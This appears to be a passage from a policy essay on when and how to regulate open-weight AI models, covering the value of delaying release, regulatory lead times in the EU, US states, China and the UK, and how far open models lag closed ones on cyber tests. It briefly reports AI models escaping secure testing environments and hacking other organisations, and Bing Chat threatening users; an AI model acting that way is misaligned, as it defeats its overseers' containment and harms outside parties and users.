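If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to be more careful. With the same figures, immediate full adoption is best only when the risk is below about 5.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the planner should begin with about half of full adoption, and at much higher risks it should begin with none.

Which assumption about learning is right depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to judge without real use. He seems to be right about these, since a laboratory can't reproduce a labour market. But researchers can test before release whether a model helps someone write malicious software or plan a biological experiment, as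 OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such tests measure the model's ability but not how many people would misuse it. Still, waiting for public use to find out would mean waiting for an attack.

Gans also limited his argument to harms like those of earlier information technology, and wrote that worries about catastrophe mostly concern AGI. His paper is therefore a good argument against a general pause on AI, but a much weaker reply to Hall, who was talking about AGI.

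Gans's practical advice is even compatible with hers. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposed small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. A developer can run these with a closed model by admitting a few users at first, and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong.

### What delay costs

In the worked example, the benefit of release was 1 per period. If it were 1.5, with everything else as in the first case, releasing now would be worth 1.5 and waiting 1.425, so the regulator should allow the release. An advocate of delay therefore has to say how much the public would lose by waiting.

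That loss can extend well beyond one postponed model. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent in response to the mere possibility that product liability law would be extended. This supports Gans's worry about discouraging useful work, but it also counts against delaying a decision. Years of uncertainty about future rules can discourage investment too, whereas a clear rule lets a developer work out what compliance will cost.

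The public would also keep part of the benefit during a delay if the developer offered the model as a closed service. Without the weights, people would lose the ability to run the model privately on their own machines, alter it freely, and do independent research that depends on the weights. They would also lose protection against a supplier who raises prices or withdraws the product. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed why some businesses value that protection. But these losses are smaller than the loss of going without the model altogether, and they are the ones that should be weighed against the risk.

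Acemoglu and Lensman's point that short delays do little harm applies less to an individual developer. Society still gets the next model, but a company that waits a year may find that competitors have made its product worthless. Developers are therefore likely to resist delays that would do little harm to everyone else.

### Rules that go out of date

Critics also doubt that an early rule would still make sense when it was needed. In August 2026 the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the process. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that he wanted a flexible framework in which companies and government share information.

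Some rules do become outdated, though forty-eight hours is an exaggeration. One example is a threshold based on the computing power used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a growing share of AI improvement comes from techniques applied after initial training, so a model below the threshold might later become more capable than one above it.

A legislature can reduce the problem of outdated rules by putting a general duty into law, such as testing the most capable models before release, and letting an agency revise the threshold for which models are covered. The duty will last longer than any specific threshold. This approach gives officials more discretion, which some critics of regulation dislike for reasons other than timing.

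The speed Cairncross described also weakens the case for waiting. If governments are too slow to keep an existing rule up to date, they are unlikely to write a new one between the first signs of danger and the next release. His argument supports choosing rules that officials can change quickly over detailed ones, but it does little to show that governments should start regulating later.

### Capture and concentrated power

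Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to licensing on political grounds. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper that proposed standards for the most capable models and discussed licences to develop them.

He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that it won't be misused. The only way to prevent misuse, he reasoned, is to keep people away from the full model and let them use a restricted service. That would give those with the full model, chiefly the staff of a few companies, far more power than everyone else. Ambitious rivals would steal the weights or build their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Newcomers would need permission from a licensing board, which existing companies would have a strong incentive to influence. If AI became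 extremely powerful, that board could be among the most powerful bodies in the world. He feared that these effects might be impossible to undo.

Howard applied the reasoning behind option value to regulation. Unlike the release of a model, a law can be reversed, but companies that profit from a licensing scheme will lobby to keep it. A legislature could set the scheme to expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it. The scheme's defenders would then have to make the case for keeping it, but its expiry would not break up any monopoly that had already formed.

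The danger also depends on what a rule demands. A duty to report test results gives nobody a veto over competitors, but a rule based on the strong version of the timing argument would create one for the most capable models, where concentrated power matters most. Supporters of that version can reduce the danger by applying the same tests to closed models, as Harris proposed, and by keeping companies off the body that decides. The second safeguard matters in practice, since US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent AI regulator in 2026 that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, according to The Straits Times.

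Howard preferred to regulate what people do with models. He would make users liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. These measures reduce dangers that exist even without AI. But liability does not deter someone who expects not to be caught, and securing every laboratory or DNA printer would take a long time. Howard called that "a big job", though smaller than policing the world's computers. If these are the main defences, they too have to be ready before a dangerous model is released.

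He also held that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This was easier to believe in 2023 than after the summer of 2026, when, as The Straits Times recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped secure testing environments and hacked other organisations. If testing counts as use, rules on use would have to cover what developers do before release.

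### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some opponents of early rules say the evidence is too thin. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of large AI models, and said the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

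Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring too much evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Companies know the most about their own failures and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, which may not be the important ones.

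A clean record can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. A vehicle that fails once in fourteen flights has about an even chance of completing nine without failing, so the record was weak evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that years without a disaster are good news. They are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a disaster would have been by then if the technology were dangerous.

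Casper and colleagues also recalled that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more proof to delay regulation. They complained that five of the seventeen authors, including Meta's vice-president for AI research, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it. A general notice that some authors had other affiliations appeared in October 2024, and the group listed individual interests when it published again in 2025.

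Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, for instance by banning its release. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 such measures and checked which ones governments had adopted by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

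Not all 15 measures work equally well for open-weight models. Registration, risk assessments and independent tests can take place before the weights are released. Usage reports and shutdown procedures do little about copies that the developer no longer controls, so evidence about an open-weight model has to be gathered early.

Two objections are that such duties are a burden and that they lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues replied to the first that the leading developers had already promised to do much of this work. That is less reassuring for a small open-source group, though thresholds could exempt it. To the second, they replied that if the new information persuaded a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy would be working as it should.

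By July 2025 the two camps had moved closer. Bommasani and a larger group urged governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, require large AI companies to disclose more about safety, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also cited the tobacco and fossil fuel cases as a warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers from many countries agree on, also asks for more transparency and "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from leading developers.

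### Deciding the response in advance

Agreement on gathering evidence supports the weak version of the timing argument, which is that governments should start work now. It does not settle whether governments may block a release, because letting them do so would be a substantive rule and needs more justification.

The NTIA wanted officials to choose their indicators in advance. Bommasani's group suggested if-then rules, under which a government would also settle its response in advance. It might, for example, require a developer to keep a model closed if independent testers found that it gave a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. People who disagree about whether or when testers will find this can still support the rule, since it has little effect until they do. Other areas of policy, such as disaster planning, already work this way.

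Such a rule also deals with Hall's worry about regulating something unknown. Legislators can decide which abilities they would consider too dangerous to publish without predicting how AGI will work. They still have to choose a capability threshold and say how sure the testers must be. The worked example suggests that proof of harm beyond doubt would be the wrong standard, because waiting was better even though the chance of harm was only 5 per cent. Without the option to wait and learn, the same 5 per cent would have justified release. A government that adopts such a rule therefore also has to pay for testers and give them the model before the public gets it.

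## How long it takes to build oversight

An if-then rule protects nobody until a regulator can enforce it and testers can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In 2024, Hall thought there was time to put this enforcement and testing in place. Governments have taken between four months and thirteen years to do comparable jobs, and much of the difference comes from what they set out to build.

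### The stages of lead time

A government has five kinds of work to do between deciding that it wants a rule and enforcing it for the first time:

1. Political agreement. Ministers and legislators settle what the rule should achieve and whom it should cover. Elections, lobbying and pressure from other governments hold this up, and usually nothing obliges anyone to finish.
2. Statute. A legislature debates, amends and passes a bill. Where several chambers or countries share the decision, all of them have to accept the same text.
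3. Detailed rules and technical standards. A law may tell developers to assess serious risks, but somebody still has to decide which tests count. Consultation takes time, companies may sue, and for AI the science of testing is itself unfinished.
4. Staff and testing capacity. The regulator hires specialists, obtains computing power and arranges access to models. It competes for staff with the companies it oversees, which usually pay more.
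5. First enforcement. Most laws give companies a grace period. After that the regulator still has to gather evidence before it can order a change or impose a fine.

Some of this work can overlap or happen out of order. Britain hired testers without passing a law. The European Union passed a law before anyone had finished the standards, so companies could not easily show they were complying with it.

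The EU's AI Act took 32 months to get from the European Commission's proposal to a political deal, and it came into force about eight months after that. The duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only a year after that.

The table gives this case and others, with each duration rounded to the nearest month.

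| Case | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Duties apply, 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Duties apply, 2 August 2028 | 87 |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | First bill, 7 February 2024 | SB 53 in force, 1 January 2026 | 23 |
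| New York, RAISE Act | Bill, 5 March 2025 | In force, 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted by October 2026 | Audits begin, 2028 | At least 14 from enactment |
| China, generative AI measures | Draft, 11 April 2023 | In force, 15 August 2023 | 4 |
| UK, frontier AI bill | Promise, 17 July 2024 | No bill by September 2026 | 26 so far |
| UK, AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, 24 April 2023 | First published test results, 20 May 2024 | 13 |
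| US workplace safety standards | First public notice | Final rule | 93 on average |
| US, recombinant DNA guidelines | Scientists' call for a pause, 26 July 1974 | Guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 23 |
| UK, IVF regulator | First birth, 25 July 1978 | Regulator opens, 1 August 1991 | 156 |

The starting points are not strictly comparable. California's total falls to 12 months if the count begins with the introduction of SB 53 in January 2025. The IVF count begins with a birth, but would be 109 months if it began with the start of the official inquiry in July 1982. Most of the counts also leave out earlier years of discussion, so they understate the time a government starting from nothing needs.

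### Europe's AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators added duties for the models themselves, though the French, German and Italian governments resisted binding ones until shortly before the December 2023 deal. Having a bill already under way probably saved time, but 44 months still passed between ChatGPT's launch and the day the Commission could enforce the new duties.

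The Act left the practical detail to a code of practice, which developers may follow to show that they comply. It was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Companies then had a year without fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office, which supervises these models, would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment. Signing is voluntary, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

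The rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI built into products such as medical devices, fell further behind. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce the technical standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the deadline for member states to name the authorities that would apply the law, but Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 had fully done so by June 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, says both delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

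The Commission had wanted to link the new start date to the readiness of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A link to readiness would have spared companies from having to comply without that support, but it would also have weakened the pressure on standards bodies and governments to finish it. With fixed dates, the December 2027 deadline could again arrive before the support is ready.

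The EU took eight months to postpone the rules, from a proposal in November 2025 to a law in force on 27 July 2026. The Act itself took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. The postponement shows that EU institutions can move quickly to relax a timetable that both companies and governments find hard to meet. It is weaker evidence that they could impose a new duty at the same speed.

The Act gives open models only a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a model under a free licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for companies building on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* withdraws this exemption from models with "systemic risks". The law presumes that a model has such risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can also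 designate a model trained with less computation if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

Developers of systemic-risk models, whether open or closed, must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that they will, which can give officials some warning during training. But developers carry out the assessment themselves, and the Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

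The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fines are serious for a company with business in Europe, but the Commission's powers are less useful after an open-weight model is released, because a corrective order cannot alter copies on private machines.

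The transition period gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. Meta published the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, after training it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. People will have had those weights for three years by the time Meta has to bring that model into compliance.

Legislators took this difficulty into account in later amendments. A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It applies even to a system built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions, which may include cleaning the training data. Under the regulation, developers are expected to correct later misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they distributed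 the system, with open-source releases given as an example. The main safeguards for models with published weights therefore have to be in place before release.

The AI Office took its first formal step, requesting information from developers, within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

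The Commission had the power to fine in August 2026, but this did not mean it could already verify what developers told it. In late November it was still asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves.

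### Three American states

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The legislature passed it in August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

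Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 followed that approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect three months later. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

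California could move this quickly partly because SB 53 leaves so much to developers. They write their own frameworks, so nobody had to agree on technical standards first. Existing offices receive the reports and enforce the law, and the state did not have to create a testing laboratory. It also dropped the part of SB 1047 that could have kept a dangerous model from being released.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law, which has no such prohibition. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

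Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The delay gives auditors time to recruit people who understand these models and work out what to check. An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own safety framework, though an annual one could easily come after the weights are public. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

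These are mostly process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues favour, and they should produce evidence for later decisions. In November 2026, California published recommendations for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. SB 53, then in force for less than 11 months, had put a first set of duties in place after a short lead time, but the state had yet to adopt the standards and emergency arrangements.

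At the federal level, testing remained voluntary, and bills to make it compulsory had not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing of such bills as uncertain under divided government.

### China's existing powers

China's regulators published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and final ones in July, which took effect on 15 August. The final text was milder than the draft, which had, for example, required companies to guarantee the truth of their training data. The final version called for effective steps to improve the data's quality.

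Four months was enough because the regulators could skip most of the first two stages. Existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already gave them the authority, so they did not need a new statute. They also had a register of algorithms, which they had opened in 2022 for recommendation systems and could extend to chatbots. Providers whose services might influence public opinion had to register and pass a security assessment.

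These controls came before domestic chatbots were widely used. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval. This is one of the few cases in which a government made AI developers wait before releasing a service to the public.

China's example is still a poor guide to how fast a government could build a review of dangerous capabilities. The measures dealt largely with what chatbots told the public, including on politics, rather than with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They covered services offered to the Chinese public and exempted research and development that did not lead to such a service. More detailed security requirements followed only in February 2024, more than ten months after the first draft of the measures, so for the first half-year companies had to comply with rules whose tests the authorities had not fully specified.

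### Testing before there is a law

The British government built testing capacity first. It announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The institute had begun testing models by February 2024 and published its first results in May, 13 months after the announcement.

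Ministers could set up the institute with money and a few senior appointments, without asking Parliament for new powers. The institute offered salaries closer to industry levels than civil servants normally receive, and developers agreed to give it early access to their models. Legislation would probably have added years, but it would also have allowed the institute to require access.

IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the institute's access in August 2026 rested on voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institute can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it has no power to stop the release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave companies non-binding advice not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

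Access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October the institute was testing such models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that testing resumed after work with developers and the US government. A British statute would have helped with a reluctant company, but it might not have overcome a US ban.

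The promised statute was never enacted. In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* says a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of that year. The government first planned a short bill requiring companies to submit models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from 2025, says ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were already fighting over.

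The delay to the UK's AI bill came in the first stage, before ministers introduced it to Parliament. Adding copyright to the bill gave them another dispute to settle first. In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the UK still had no comprehensive AI law. A backbench MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it was unlikely to pass without government support.

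*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan announced new plans, including possible changes to a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also reports her concern that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services. Amending a bill already in Parliament could still save months if ministers decide what they want to add.

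The EU's AI Office has the powers that Britain's institute lacks, but few people to use them. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act was law, but it officially became operational in August 2025, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance, 38 on AI safety, and the rest, about half, in four other teams. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

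The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the two teams most involved in oversight, those teams would have 110 members. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, suggests that the work will probably take more than 150. It attributes the slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales, which make it hard to compete with AI companies. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would make better use of a small staff, but someone would still have to notice when a less prominent developer released an equally capable open model.

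The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and helps develop standards. Unlike the AI Office, it cannot investigate or fine developers, so the two have different staffing needs. Congress allowed the center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial funding. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November it published its first test of a leading model, carried out jointly with the British institute. This was just over a year after the American institute was announced, about as long as Britain took to publish its own first results.

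Two governments have each started a competent testing body in roughly a year, but neither gave its body the power to delay a release when setting it up.

### Workplace safety, gene splicing and IVF

The third stage alone can take years. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had the power to set workplace safety standards since the early 1970s, so it does not need a new law for each one. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, and the slowest, for scaffolding on building sites, took 19 years.

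More than half of that time passed before OSHA published a proposal. Its staff had to show that each standard was technically possible and affordable in every industry it would affect. To do this, they visited workplaces, usually with the employer's permission, and ran surveys, which could take a year to design and get approved. After publishing a proposal, OSHA needed another 39 months on average for hearings, comments and revisions. Officials and outside experts also blamed changing priorities and the courts' demand for strong evidence for the delays.

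Deadlines seem to have sped up the work. The nine standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100. But Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines do not explain the whole difference.

OSHA is slow even for an American agency. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA took about 50 per cent longer to adopt rules than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. At those ratios, a typical rule would take roughly five years at the EPA and less than four at the Transportation Department.

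OSHA had once acted much faster. When Congress created the agency, it told OSHA to adopt existing industry and federal standards within two years and let it skip public comment. This worked because the standards were already written, but most of them had still not changed four decades later. AI regulators have far fewer existing standards to adopt. They could adopt developers' own safety frameworks, as California has in effect done, though companies wrote those frameworks for themselves.

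The fastest standard in GAO's sample, OSHA's 1989 update of its exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, took only 15 months. A court later threw out the whole update because OSHA had not justified each limit individually, so a process should not be judged by speed alone. A rushed threshold for AI models could fail in the same way, and if a court struck it down shortly before a release, the regulator would have no time to write another.

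Biologists had rules for recombinant DNA much sooner. The technique joins genetic material from different organisms, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with it. They feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. The following February, scientists outlined a safety system at a conference in Asilomar, California. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and required more secure laboratories for others according to their risk.

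The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research 23 months after scientists called for a pause on some experiments, and well before the technique was widely used. American regulators did not approve the first drug made with it, human insulin, until 1982. Researchers mostly kept to the pause, which was feasible because few laboratories could do the work and many of them depended on NIH grants. NIH did not need a statute because it could attach conditions to its own funding. The guidelines did not formally bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none.

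A pause like the one biologists adopted in 1974 would be harder to maintain among AI developers, because they have investors and competitors, do not rely on a single public funder, and sometimes work in countries with different rules. The effects of a breach could also spread further, because a developer who publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, while a biologist might have broken the 1974 pause without giving every other laboratory the means to repeat the experiment.

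In Britain, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was in use long before it was regulated. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978, and the regulator began licensing clinics 13 years later. The government did not appoint an inquiry until 1982, and the inquiry reported in 1984. MPs disagreed deeply about research on human embryos, and in 1985 a bill to ban it won a large majority in an early vote but ran out of time. Parliament passed a law in 1990. Doctors treated thousands of patients in the meantime, and a voluntary licensing scheme began in 1985.

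After those 13 years, the regulator could still inspect every IVF clinic, set conditions and close those that failed to meet them, because treatment took place in a limited number of known buildings. People who think regulation can follow a technology sometimes find this example reassuring. It is a fair comparison for closed models but not for open-weight ones, because someone who already has a copy can use it without going through a provider that a regulator could inspect or close.

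### What makes oversight fast or slow

Among these cases, recombinant DNA and Chinese chatbots are the clearest examples of rules that came before wide use. In both, the regulators could already make people wait, because NIH controlled grants and the Chinese authorities controlled access to the domestic market. Workplace standards and IVF rules came after the practices they covered had been going on for years. The European and American AI laws also came after chatbots were in wide use, but they are not late for every purpose, since the timing argument concerns capabilities that future open-weight models may have.

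Existing legal authority saved the most time because it let regulators avoid the bargaining that occupied the EU for 32 months and has kept the UK from introducing a bill. But authority is not enough to make an agency fast if it also has to prove its case industry by industry, as OSHA does. China's regulators and NIH could require precautions without such proof, which made them faster but gave the people they regulated fewer ways to challenge a bad rule.

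The time needed also depends on what the rule requires. A legislature can quickly require companies to publish a plan or report an accident. Requiring them to pass a test takes longer, because someone has to develop the test, defend it against objections and employ people who can run it. California took 23 months, including a veto, to enact a law requiring plans and reports. The EU took 63 months to begin enforcing duties that include testing for serious risks, and it still relied heavily on developers' own assessments.

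None of the governments in the table has yet combined tests for dangerous capabilities, independent staff to run them and a legal power to hold back an open-weight release. Britain has the testers, and the EU has some of the legal powers. A government that began work on all three in January 2027 would finish in late 2028 at New York's pace, or in spring 2032 at the EU's. The earlier date is probably optimistic for a rule that can block a release, because California and New York both dropped that power before their bills became law. Britain might finish sooner by returning to its original short bill, since the institute that would do the testing already exists, but it would first have to settle the political disagreement that stopped the bill in 2025.

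## How soon open models follow closed ones, and what the gap allows

If a government's rules are not ready when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, it still has time to act before open-weight models gain the same capability. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put this lag at three to ten months. Of the laws compared in the previous section, only China's measures on generative AI went from first draft to enforcement that quickly. A few months may be enough for other preparations, such as repairing vulnerable software.

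### How researchers measure the lag

Many estimates use an index that combines scores from a range of tests. Researchers take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which the closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is not an estimate of how long open models will take to gain the other nine points.

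Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of eight points since January 2026 on the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. Scores for individual models are less precise than such averages suggest. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, one of the strongest closed models at the time.

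The lag measured by an index may also be longer or shorter than the lag in the ability that matters for safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore compared models on cyberattack alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks, including a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack on that network had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

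On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On the company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these comparisons and from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which was five months behind on the short tasks. On the company network, however, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not the best of its time.

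Epoch AI's newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), combines the two methods by building an index from cyber tests only. The table also includes a result from Epoch's *Open-weight models* on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Published | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | 3 on average |
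| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson, same index since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber tests of open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry, GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | 6–7 |

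These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew slightly between Epoch's first two estimates, while the cyber lag shrank on AISI's tests. Epoch's October estimate of the cyber lag was longer, but it was based on different tests and a newer model, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

### What the measurements miss

A model trained on questions like those in public tests may do well on the tests without being as capable in other work. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average of four months, the real lag would be nearer eight. But the data were imperfect, and the paper notes that some private testers may have run open models through hosting companies that delivered a degraded version.

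The gap between closed and open models is usually measured from the closed model's release. Companies may have stronger models they have not yet released, so the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in an open model could be longer. Outsiders can use that extra time to prepare only if the company tells them what its model can do.

Other omissions make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The figures also leave out any improvements that people make to an open model after its release.

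The simulated networks also lacked the security staff and monitoring that a well-defended company would have. The results are therefore weak evidence of what open or closed models could do in a real attack, though this matters less when comparing the two. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

### Preparing during the gap

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed making the most of this gap, the adaptation buffer, instead of keeping dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. She pointed out that during the buffer, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI.

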